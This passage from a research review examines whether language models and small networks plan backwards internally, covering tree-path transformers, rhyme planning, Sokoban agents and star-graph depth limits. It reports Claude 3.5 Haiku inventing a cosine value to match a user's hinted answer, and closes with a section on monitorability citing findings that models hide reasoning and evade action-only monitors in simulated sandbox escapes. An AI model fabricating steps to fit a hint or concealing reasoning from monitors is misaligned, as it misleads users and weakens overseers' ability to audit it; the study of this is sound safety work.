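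There was no matching forward task, and a solver could also look for a complete game by searching forwards, so the results don't isolate the effect of working backwards. Pricope did not measure how many worked explanations of such puzzles the training data contained, but suspects there were few, since online collections often give only the solution. A lack of examples would also fit one of the explanations Ren and colleagues proposed for GPT-4o. Training can help in at least some cases. *Construting Reverse Thinking* (2026) reports that a model scored higher on several mathematics tests after being trained to reason backwards.

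## Whether networks work backwards internally

To find out whether a model works backwards without writing the steps down, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another. Their clearest example of backward chaining comes from a very small transformer that finds paths through trees. The evidence from large language models is thinner, and much of what researchers call "backward planning" in them is not backward chaining.

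### A small transformer that climbs a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a transformer with six layers and 1.2 million parameters on 150,000 random trees. Each tree had 16 nodes, with at most two branches below any node. The network received a shuffled list of the tree's connections, then the goal, which was always a leaf (a node with nothing below it), and then the root, the node at the top. It had to write the path from the root to the goal one node at a time, with no other steps in between. It wrote the exact path for 99.7% of 15,000 trees it had never seen.

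As in a star graph, the way back from the goal involves no choices, because each node has only one parent. Suppose the path is 7 → 3 → 9 → 14, where 7 is the root and 14 the goal, and other branches leave 7, 3 and 9. To write the first node after 7, the network has to choose 3 over the root's other child. It does this in a single forward pass by climbing one level per layer:

| Layer | What the layer copies to the last position in the text | Node |
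|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal | 14 |
| 2 | The goal's parent | 9 |
| 3 | The next node up | 3 |
| 4 | The next node up | 7 |

The chain has reached the root, so the next node on the path is 3. After writing 3, the network starts again from the goal to find the node after that. With six layers, it can climb at most five levels in one pass.

The climb depends on preparation in the first layer. In the list, the connection 9 → 14 takes up two positions, one for each node. The first layer copies the 9 into the position of the 14, so that position then holds the whole connection. To find the parent of 14, an attention head in a later layer attends to that position and copies the 9 from it. Brinkmann and colleagues call these heads "deduction heads".

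They checked the first layer with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations, in this case which two nodes a connection joins. At the position of the connection's second node, the probe scored 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. At the position of the first node it reached only 0.19, because attention in this kind of model can use earlier text but not later text. A high score shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, since probes can also pick up information that has no effect on the output.

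To test the climb, the researchers used a stricter method called causal scrubbing. They state exactly what they think an activation represents, then replace it with the activation from a different input where it should represent the same thing. If they are right, the network should work as well as before. They hypothesized that the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 levels above the goal, so layer 3 should write the node two levels up. If the path in a second tree ends 3 → 6 → 11 and the goal is 11, node 3 is again two levels above the goal. The network should then work just as well when the output of layer 3 is swapped between the two trees, even if they have nothing else in common.

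The measure of success is

recovered share = (*L*_scrubbed − *L*_random) / (*L*_model − *L*_random),

where *L* is the loss, or prediction error, of the network after the swap, of random guessing, and of the intact network. A value of 1 means that the swap did no harm. For goals up to five levels away, the recovered share was close to 1. This is strong evidence of backward chaining, because it confirms what each head contributes to the climb as well as the fact that the head matters. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in small transformers that had learned to solve star graphs, where attention concentrated on the path from the target back to the source.

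### Goals more than five levels away

When a goal is too far from the root for a single climb, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores the results in positions it no longer needs, such as the commas in the list. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. Suppose the last position holds the path B → C → G, where G is the goal, and a comma's position holds A → E → B. Both paths contain B, so the network can join them and get from G to A without climbing every level in turn.

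A probe could read these extra paths from the register tokens with a score of 0.93. To test whether the paths affected the answer, the researchers used activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of the network into another and seeing whether the output changes. Replacing the contents of the register tokens with those from other trees made no difference when the goal was up to four levels away and very little at five, but had a significant effect beyond that. The network therefore relies on the extra paths for the problems that require them.

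These paths are a looser kind of working backwards. Each one leads upwards, but from a node the network picked before it could compute whether that node was on the way to the goal. The network works out several such paths in advance, and one of them may turn out to be useful.

The last two layers also apply a rule of thumb that ignores the goal. It favours children of the current node that have children of their own, since a leaf is a dead end unless it is the goal. Each connection in the list lowers the score of its lower node and raises the score of its upper node, but the heads ignore connections that leave the current node. As a result, scores fall for leaves elsewhere in the tree, stay roughly the same for most other nodes, and rise for children of the current node that have children. The rule works best on long paths, which have fewer forks in trees of this size.

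On these longer problems, causal scrubbing still supports the account of the first four layers but not of the last two, where the swaps make the network assign high probability to wrong nodes. So even a network with six attention heads and a single task learned three methods, one of which looks forwards.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Nobody can yet describe a large language model this completely. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model, replacing part of the network with 30 million "features", units that often respond to a single recognisable concept, such as the word "rabbit". For a given prompt, they traced which features activated which others, then tested the explanation by strengthening or suppressing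 the same features in the original model.

In one prompt, the researchers asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" by activating features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the middle of the line to suit "habit".

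The researchers could also make the model end a line with a word they chose. In another poem, about moonlight, the model's second line was originally "Illuminating the peaceful night". After they activated a feature for "green" at the line break, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across 25 poems, the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time.

Lindsey and colleagues describe this as working backwards from a goal, and later papers call it backward planning. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines backward planning as using a representation of a later word to generate the words before it.

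Backward chaining is more demanding because each step has to find something that must hold before the goal. Many different lines could end with "rabbit", so very little has to come before it, and the model still writes its line from left to right. In this respect, the model is more like the planner FF than a program that chains backwards.

### An answer worked back from a hint

The second case from Haiku is closer to backward chaining. A user asked for a calculation that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't calculate this cosine without a tool, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and then multiplied by 5 to get 4.

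Features for the hinted 4 and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 combined to produce 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model's answer moved away from 0.8. When they changed the hint, the written steps consistently ended at the new number.

This is a real backward step. The goal is 4 and the last operation is multiplication by 5, so the value before it must be 0.8. But the chain never reaches a known fact. Haiku presented 0.8 as a result, whereas a careful solver would treat it as a condition and check whether the cosine of 23,423 radians meets it. The cosine is about 0.76, so it doesn't.

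The written solution looks like an ordinary forward calculation, with the cosine first and the multiplication second. Anyone counting strategies in the text would probably label it forward chaining, so such counts can miss backward steps.

Haiku didn't always use a hint. When asked for the square root of 0.64, which it could calculate, it did so and gave the right answer whatever the user suggested. Both results fit the idea that the model works backwards when it can't work forwards, but two problems are too few to establish that. Lindsey and colleagues also couldn't explain why the model used the hint at all, because their method doesn't trace what directs the network's attention.

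Their examples come from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which their method gave satisfying results. Even among the poems, they found features for a planned word in only about half. The examples show that Haiku can do these things, but give little idea of how often it does.

### The same questions in open models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for planning in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They counted a feature as planning only if it represented a word the model would write later, and if suppressing it early changed the next word, changed at least one word in between, and removed the later word. Given the line about the carrot, Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met both conditions. The features for "habit" mattered only at the end of the line, so the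 model seems to have improvised until it reached the rhyme.

Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left 36 unlabelled. One planning task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. After naming the list, the model could either close the bracket, which would sort the pairs in the default way, or write a comma and add a sorting rule. It wrote the comma, and features for the "1" in the rule were active before it did so (programmers count from 0, so 1 means the second element). When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket and the program failed its test. This is nearer to a backward step than the rhymes are, because the rule can't appear unless the comma comes first.

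Nainani and colleagues also tested the base version of the model, which had pretraining but not instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In some of its failures, it planned towards the wrong word. In one, suppressing the features for a mistaken minus sign was enough to produce the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that is already there. The examples fit that conclusion, but the sample is small and the planning tasks may have been harder.

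Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a much broader conclusion, describing implicit planning as universal among them. Their method, steering, does not require features. They average the activations at the end of many lines that rhyme with, for example, "light", subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sing", and add the difference to the model's activations as it reads a new first line. After a line about a bird's wing, one Gemma model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" with it.

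To test whether the middle of a line prepares for the rhyme, researchers removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. In every model, this word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance would predict. Steering also affected answers to questions. When a model was about to answer "an eye", steering it towards "heart" made it more likely to write "a" first.

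Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found much less planning of this kind in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They steered the models towards a new rhyme and compared two unfinished second lines, one written with steering and one without. If the model had used the steered line to prepare for the new rhyme, that rhyme should have been more likely to follow it. But the new rhyme was about equally likely after either line, even though steering had changed the words.

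The same models did plan over very short distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" because the next word will be "accountant". Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and suppressing them made "an" less likely. Only the 14-billion-parameter model was consistently good at this, while the smallest always wrote "a".

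Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Maar and colleagues count any above-chance tendency towards the rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen require the steered line to suit the new rhyme better than the original line does. It also matters where in the text the model gets its information about the rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined 14 models and found that probes could often identify the coming rhyme from the larger models' activations at the line break. They then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, either at the line break or at the last word of the first line. The table shows how often the second line switched to the other rhyme in four models.

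| | Patched at the last word of the first line | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. The others continued to rely on the word they had to rhyme with, although the probes had also found the coming rhyme at the line break in some of them. The figures come from five pairs of couplets, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is very large. A probe can't establish that a model has a plan, because it can find information that the model doesn't use.

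It also weakens part of the case for universal planning. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, but steering there changes the model's record of the word it has to rhyme with. The rhyme would change even if the model had planned nothing and only looked back at that word when it reached the end of the second line. The test with a new last word avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that many models prepare for a rhyme, at least slightly.

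Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model has to learn each kind of planning separately, and will do so only if the situation is common enough in its training text and affects its prediction error enough. Text requires a choice between "a" and "an" far more often than it requires preparing for a rhyme, so this hypothesis would explain why one model can plan for a noun but not for a couplet.

### Plans that grow from both ends

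Some of the best evidence of internal backward search comes from a network that doesn't use language. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible. The agent learned by trial and error on 8 × 8 boards with four boxes, and its designers gave it no separate program for simulating moves. The agent's internal state is a grid that matches the board, and the agent updates this grid several times before each move.

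The researchers trained probes to read, from each square of the grid, whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Together, these readings map the agent's planned routes. The maps were incomplete at first and filled in with successive updates. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, its maps became more accurate.

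They also changed the maps to see whether the agent would follow them. In levels designed with a short and a long route for one box, they added activations that marked the short route as unused and pointed the box towards the long one. Doing this in the network's last layer made the agent take the long route in 81% of cases, compared with 4% when they added random activations of similar size. The maps therefore help to determine what the agent does.

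The backward half of this process is backward chaining. For a box to reach a target from the left, it must first be on the square to the left of the target. That square becomes a subgoal, and the same reasoning then applies to it. Searching from both ends also suits the puzzle, because the forward and backward branching factors are about equal. On an open board, a box can move in up to four directions and could have arrived from up to four.

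Bush and colleagues based their description of the search on examples of how the maps developed. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the mechanism in a network of the same design. It consists of kernels, small sets of weights that the network applies to every square. Some extend a route forwards from a box by one square, and others extend it backwards from a target. The network also has a form of backtracking, in which negative values spread back along a route that meets an obstacle and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace them.

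Taufeeque and colleagues found similar kernels in four more networks that they trained from different random starting points, so the first result was not due to chance in a single training run. They also predicted that, if the kernels build the routes, stronger kernels should sustain longer routes. Multiplying the kernels by 1.4 allowed an agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level.

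### From small networks to large ones

Brinkmann and colleagues show that a transformer can learn to chain backwards inside a forward pass, even though it writes from left to right. Writing order alone therefore can't prevent a model from working backwards before it writes, which matters for explaining GPT-4o's poor backward plans. The limit of one level per layer may also apply to larger models, but they have many more layers. Qwen3-32B has 64 and Llama-3.1-70B has 80, although those layers are also used for other computation.

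Large models also contain similar parts. Deduction heads resemble the induction heads that researchers have found in ordinary language models. Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the rhyme information at the line break to five attention heads that copy it from the rhyme word. But copying a rhyme takes one step, while the small transformer repeats its copying step up to five times, each time starting from the previous result. None of these studies found such a chain in a large language model, and the longest backward chain they traced in one is Haiku's single division by 5.

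There are good reasons to expect large models to differ from these networks. Brinkmann and colleagues gave each node two tokens, one for the start of a connection and one for the end, which makes the right connection easier to find than it would be in ordinary text. They also analysed only lists that ran from the leaves up to the root, although the training lists were in random order. Most importantly, their network had only one task to learn. The Sokoban agent had an advantage that language models lack, an internal grid that lets a route spread from each square to its neighbours.

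A large model may not have a single mechanism for working backwards. Maar and colleagues found that one Gemma model used different attention heads to plan a rhyme and to plan an answer, so evidence of planning on one task is only weak evidence of planning on another.

Evidence is lacking partly because causal scrubbing requires a precise hypothesis about each part of the network, which is feasible for six heads but not for thousands. The language models in these studies are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026. A more practical test would be to give a large model the tree problem, ask for the next node without any written steps, and patch in activations from a tree with a different node two levels above the goal. If the model works up the tree from the goal, patching at some layer should change its answer to fit the other tree.

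## Whether a network can discover the strategy from final answers alone

Brinkmann's small transformer learned to trace a tree from the goal back up to the root, although its training examples only showed paths running down from the root. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models to write the whole path on a star graph, and the models never learned which branch to take, even though star graphs look easier because their branches never fork. Later experiments, which explain much of the difference, show that a network can discover a backward trace, or another search of similar depth, without ever seeing one written out, but that it usually needs some easy problems to start from.

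### Why models trained on whole paths learn to copy

In the star graph with branches A, B and C, the model must write the path source, B1, B2, B3. During training, it predicts each node from the list of connections, the target and the true path so far. When it predicts B2, it already has B1, so it only needs to find the connection that starts at B1 and copy the other end. B3 follows from B2 in the same way, so only B1 requires planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this copying the "Clever Hans cheat", after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

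Once the model can predict B2 and B3 by copying, training on those nodes no longer teaches it to trace the path back from the target. It has to learn that from B1 alone, which is very hard. Suppose a network could carry out any of ten operations at each step of a trace, and only "find the node before this one" is right. A trace of five steps then has 10⁵ = 100,000 possible combinations of operations. A network with four of the five steps right would still arrive at the wrong node, so it would do no better than a network with none right, and training could not build up the correct trace one step at a time. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove a general version of this argument. If a task needs *l* operations from a set of |*C*| candidates, and a single wrong operation completely changes the answer, then learning from the first node alone takes time that grows at least as fast as |*C*|^*l*.

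The researchers tested a small transformer, the pretrained model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a network that doesn't rely on attention. The models learned up to 200,000 training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about one time in *k*, the same rate as guessing. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) points out that this happened even with only two branches. When the researchers supplied a random neighbour of the source as the first node, the models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not the target was there.

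On the star graphs, the models chose the branch at random but rarely made mistakes once they were on it. This failure is different from the one in the better-known criticism of language models, which is that their small errors add up. For example, a model with a 1% chance of error on each token has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens.

The task became easy when the researchers reversed the path, so that the model wrote B3, B2, B1 and then the source. The model no longer had to choose a branch, and even models trained from scratch succeeded. In another version, the researchers kept the original order but replaced the true earlier nodes in the input with a meaningless symbol, which left nothing to copy. Most graphs were then too hard for the models to learn. They did learn some of the easier ones, starting with the nodes closest to the target. Bachmann and Nagarajan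 suggest this happens because finding the node before the target takes only one look-up, and a network that can do that needs just one more look-up to find the next node back. If they are right, these models learned to trace the path backward one step at a time, with the nodes near the target serving as the easy problems.

### Mixing shallow and deep problems

Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, gave small transformers problems that were easy in a more obvious way. They asked only for the next node on the way to the goal, so the model had nothing to copy, and they controlled how far ahead it had to look. Their graphs could fork and rejoin. The researchers measured difficulty by the "lookahead", the length of the path to the goal or of the longest competing path, whichever is shorter. For example, if every wrong branch ends after two steps, a two-step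 search can rule them all out, however distant the goal is.

The researchers trained six-layer transformers on 883 million graphs of up to 41 nodes. Drawing the graphs at random worked badly because nearly all of them had a lookahead of one or two. The resulting model had low accuracy at a lookahead of five, although its training data included such graphs. They then made every lookahead up to 20 equally common and designed the graphs so that rules of thumb wouldn't help. The model trained on these graphs was almost perfect on every test. Another model, trained on lookaheads up to 12, could also solve graphs with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but no deeper.

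At each node's place in the input, these networks stored a set of other nodes reachable from that node, and each layer merged sets that overlapped. This is not quite backward chaining. If node 3 is reachable from node 1, and node 5 from node 3, the next layer can record that 5 is reachable from 1. The distance covered can double at every layer, so six layers could in theory cover 2⁶ = 64 steps, whereas Brinkmann's network climbed one level per layer. Saparov and colleagues point out that a network could equally store the nodes that *lead to* each node, which would be a backward search. We therefore can't tell from a network's success at a given depth which way it is searching.

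The networks also had an advantage over most language models, because each position in the input could attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. Even so, they had more difficulty learning as the graphs grew, and larger models didn't learn more reliably. Letting the model write out a depth-first search, which follows one path to a dead end and then backtracks, didn't solve the problem either. Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training will not teach future transformers to search, although they say much larger models might behave differently. All of their models were tiny, so their results are weak evidence about large ones.

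### Training at a single depth

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu and colleagues asked what happens without any easy problems. Their models had to name only the first node on the right branch of a star graph, and each model trained on graphs of a single depth *m*. A partial trace was therefore worth nothing. Since guessing works better with fewer branches, they converted accuracy to a score they call skill:

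skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*),

where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. They tested graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, and counted a depth as reached if the model clearly beat guessing with at least one of these.

| Model | Training examples per type of graph | Greatest depth learned |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | 100,000 | 3 |
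| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |

The small transformer was trained from scratch, and its three steps of latent planning are already more than Bachmann and Nagarajan's results would suggest. The others were pretrained language models that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned, and their planning was also latent.

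The models first learned to name any neighbour of the source, which is equivalent to guessing a branch. Then they either discovered the full method quite suddenly and became almost perfect, or never discovered it. When the small transformer failed to discover it, it memorised the training graphs, which didn't help on new ones. It couldn't reach depth four even with up to 32 layers, more attention heads or wider layers. The large models handled ten branches easily, which the small one couldn't, so greater size helped much more with breadth than with depth.

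The exact limits are uncertain. At depth five, Qwen3-32B succeeded with four and five branches but failed with two, three and ten. GPT-4o succeeded with every number except four. Four branches can't be inherently harder than ten, so whether training produces the method at this depth may depend partly on luck. The number of training examples also fell from 100,000 for the smallest model to 100 for GPT-4o, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of model size. Xu and colleagues accept that more data might raise the limit, but they doubt it would raise it much, because performance collapses so abruptly from one depth to the next and extra data didn't make the open models succeed.

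No model learned anything useful when trained on graphs of depth six, seven or eight. But models that had learned the method at depth five could use it on graphs that deep, with accuracy falling as the depth increased. The paper's summary gives the limit as eight steps, although in its detailed results GPT-4o is still above chance at nine. The networks therefore couldn't discover the method from six-step problems, even though they were able to carry out a six-step trace.

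### Evidence that the trace runs backwards

The mistakes are also some evidence that the models work backwards from the target. When a fine-tuned model failed on a deeper graph, it often named a node on the correct branch that was too far from the source. Such mistakes made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. A model that traced back from the target and ran out of steps would make this mistake, but there is no obvious reason why one that searched outwards from the source would.

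Xu and colleagues also measured how the small transformer's last position divides its attention among the connections in the list, and calculated the share that goes to connections on the right path. A network that attended equally to every connection would give the right path a share of 1/*k*. At depth four, where the network failed, the shares were 0.49, 0.34, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 for 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, almost exactly 1/*k*. At depth three, where it succeeded, the share was well above 1/*k* with three or more branches. With four or five branches, the earlier layers attended to the target and later ones moved along the branch towards the source.

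With two branches, the share stayed near one half even when the network succeeded. The network may have followed one branch forwards and, if the target wasn't there, chosen the other. So even on a star graph, a correct answer doesn't prove that a network worked backwards. Xu and colleagues also didn't alter the network's activations to check that the attention pattern produced the answer, so their attention measurements are weaker evidence than causal scrubbing would be.

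### GPT-5.4 without fine-tuning

OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues could only prompt it, with its written reasoning switched off. The model reached a depth of five with instructions alone and seven when the prompt included three example problems with only their answers. On the other models, prompting did roughly as well as fine-tuning but less reliably, so Xu and colleagues treat seven as a lower bound on the depth GPT-5.4 could learn.

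The figure of five is probably too low. At depth six, without examples, GPT-5.4's skill was between 0.10 and 0.23 at every number of branches tested. None of these five results passed the strict statistical test on its own, but luck is very unlikely to have produced all of them.

Xu and colleagues emphasise how little the limit has moved between two OpenAI models given instructions alone, from four steps for GPT-4o to five for GPT-5.4. With solved examples, however, the improvement was large. Average skill on graphs of depth five rose from about 0.07 for GPT-4o to 0.82 for GPT-5.4, although both models eventually fail as the branches get longer.

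### Learning from a written trace

The difficulty almost disappears when models are trained on demonstrations of the method. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the open models to write the nodes from the target back to the first node on the branch, using a prompt that also explained the procedure. The models learned this in about 20 training updates and solved graphs of depth 20, the greatest depth tested, with almost perfect accuracy. The small transformer also learned most types of graph this way, but failed on some with five or ten branches.

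Teaching a model to reason in writing can also extend how far it plans without writing, at least on simple graphs. In a further experiment, the researchers trained the small transformer on the full trace and then removed nodes from the start of the text, one after another, until only the answer remained. On graphs with two branches, the transformer could then plan six steps without writing them out, up from the three it had discovered without help. With three or more branches, it still got no further than three steps.

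Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, prove that ordinary training can teach this kind of backward trace. They use Brinkmann's tree task with a one-layer transformer, which writes out intermediate steps to make up for having fewer layers. If the path is 7 → 3 → 9 → 14, it first writes the connections from 14 to 9, 9 to 3 and 3 to 7, and then the same connections in the opposite order. One attention head finds the next node, while the other detects the root and switches from the backward stage to the forward one.

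According to their theorems, gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting a network to reduce its errors) brings the training error as close to zero as desired, and the trained network also works on trees it has never seen, including ones of different shapes. Reducing the error a hundredfold takes at most about a hundred times as many updates for the backward trace alone, and at most about a thousand times as many for both stages. The proofs assume that the training trees are perfectly regular, with two branches at every fork, that every node has a representation unrelated to the others, and that some of the network's weights are fixed in advance. They also assume that the training examples spell out the entire backward path, so the theorems explain how a network learns a strategy from demonstrations but not how it could find one from answers alone.

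### What easy problems contribute

Ran-Milo and colleagues give the most complete explanation of how a model can learn from final answers alone. In their two-chain task, a model rewarded only for naming the right end node learns to follow the chain forwards to that node. They also explain why the model needs some problems that start near the end of the chain.

Early in training, the model sometimes jumps to another part of the graph. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish on either chain, so it earns the reward half the time by chance. If the risk of a jump is 20% at each step, the model gets through three steps without one 51% of the time, but through 30 steps only 0.1% of the time. If training reduces the risk to 15%, these figures rise to 61% and 0.8%. This small improvement noticeably raises the reward on short problems but barely changes it on long ones, so only the short problems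 give training a clear direction.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove two theorems about this for chains of *n* nodes. In the first, a share *c* of the training problems start within a fixed distance of the end, and the rest start far away. After training time of at most about *n*²/(*c*ε²), each step the model writes is a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε, on problems of any difficulty. The requirement that the rest start far away seems to be an artefact of the proof, because training also worked with problems that started at intermediate distances. The second theorem shows that training fails without easy problems, when every problem starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end.

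The slight initial competence that the theorems assume is a preference for forward over backward steps, which helps determine which direction training amplifies. Besides the simplified one-layer network, the theorems assume some initial chance of switching chains, training that changes only the attention weights, and updates that follow the exact average reward. In small experiments, the researchers relaxed several of these assumptions and got similar results.

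They also tried reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a pretrained 3-billion-parameter model, using systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. After training only on problems of complexity 15, it solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. After training on an even mixture of complexities from 1 to 15, it solved 96.2%. A mixture from 1 to 10 was nearly as good, at 91.6%, although it included none of the hardest problems, but training on very simple problems alone was not enough.

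In a version where the relevant variables formed a single chain, the trained model did work backwards. Suppose *a* = 3, *b* = *a* + 2 and *c* = 2*b*, and the question asks for *c*. Tracing back from *c* shows that it depends on *b*, which depends on *a*. Calculating forward then gives 3, 5 and 10. A language model labelled 100 correct solutions and found this pattern in 98. The reward covered only the final answer and its format, so this stage of training did not demonstrate the method. But Qwen may already have learned the strategy in pretraining.

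Training on problems that are too hard may even steer a network away from the correct strategy. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, study networks that have to decide which nodes of a graph are connected. They prove that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can do this when the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between two nodes, is at most 3^*L* steps (9 for two layers, 27 for three). If most training graphs are within this limit, the network learns a correct algorithm; if most are beyond it, the network learns a rule of thumb based on how many connections each node has. Standard transformers also learned the correct algorithm when they were trained only on graphs within the limit.

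These results help explain the failures at a fixed depth. A network that can already trace four steps has only one more to learn when it meets a five-step problem, while one that has learned nothing has to get all five right at once. Brinkmann's random trees mixed short paths with long ones, which may be why the network trained on them learned to climb backward even though it could have copied part of the path.

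### Learning to search and backtrack

Chains and star graphs are unusually simple because each can be followed in one direction without making any choices. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a problem that requires real search. Their model explores a hidden tree with *k* branches at each fork. It observes only its current node and whether that node is a fork, a dead end or the goal. It can move down a branch or back up, and it receives a reward only for reaching the goal.

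The researchers trained the model on trees of depth one until it nearly always succeeded, and then on trees of depth two. They prove that it learns depth-first search and can find the goal in much deeper trees. Training on depth one alone isn't enough, because the model learns to leave a dead end but never has to leave a fork whose branches have all failed. In a deeper tree, a model trained this way has to choose correctly at the first attempt at every level except the last. With three branches at each fork and a depth of four, the chance of doing so is (1/3)³, or about 4%.

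The proof assumes a two-head transformer with convenient representations, a goal equally likely to be at the end of any branch, and a second training stage that adjusts only some of the weights. The setting also makes backtracking easier to discover, since moving up is one of the available actions and repeating an action ends the attempt. Within those limits, the proof shows that a network can learn when to backtrack without being given any examples of a complete search.

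Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, consider the more familiar case in which the model receives the whole graph. They prove that two layers are enough for an efficient depth-first search and that one is not. On dense graphs with *N* nodes, the required capacity (the number of attention heads times their width and numerical precision) grows as *N*² with one layer but only as *N* log *N* with two. With *k* layers, the network can look 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps ahead before each move, which is 2 steps for three layers and 129 for ten.

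Those figures describe what a suitably built network *could* do, not what training produces. The learning theorem covers only two layers, and the researchers set the first by hand. It assumes training on demonstrations of depth-first search on one carefully chosen graph, with the nodes relabelled in every possible way. From a suitable starting point, the network then learns to make valid moves on any graph with the same number of nodes.

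In both papers, the searches start at the source and backtrack when they fail. The only one of these theorems about a backward trace requires written demonstrations, and in those about learning from rewards, the learning produces forward strategies. The best evidence that a network can discover a backward trace from answers alone therefore comes from the star-graph experiments, where the small transformer managed three steps.

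### Reading a model's reasoning

Xu and colleagues conclude that if models can plan only a few steps silently, they have to write down longer plans, which people or monitoring programs can then read. They cite evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the task. On a 20-step star graph, for example, a model that wrote nothing down would probably have to guess.

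The depth limits make this argument seem stronger than it is. Unlike experiments that train at a single fixed depth, ordinary training text contains easy and hard versions of many problems, and that mixture let Saparov and colleagues' tiny networks search many steps ahead. Developers could also train models to shorten their written reasoning, as in the experiment that removed nodes from the trace. Even a model limited to a few silent steps per token might combine them over a longer response without describing them.

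In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

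These findings are compatible with the star-graph results. A model may solve a hard problem silently by recognising a familiar type or doing many short calculations in parallel, and neither requires a long chain of dependent steps. But the findings do make it risky to treat seven steps as a lasting limit. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 is another reason for caution, and stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.4, which dates from March 2026.

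The Institute also says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. An earlier report, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, explains why this matters: overseers need to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. For each of these purposes, how much a missing trace reveals depends on the length of the problem. A strong model may well work out three or four backward steps without writing them down, so their absence from the text doesn't show that it didn't plan. A missing trace is much more informative when the plan needs twenty steps, provided that the problem has no shortcut and the model hasn't seen the answer before.

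## How pretraining and fine-tuning examples supply strategies

Small networks trained only on final answers seldom learn to produce a long backward trace. But before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on a great deal of worked mathematics, some of which shows people working backwards. In the best-known evidence that such examples matter, Gandhi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about a thousand of them could make a model that had gained little from reinforcement learning gain a lot. Their evidence is strong for backtracking and verification but much weaker for backward chaining.

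### Two models with the same training

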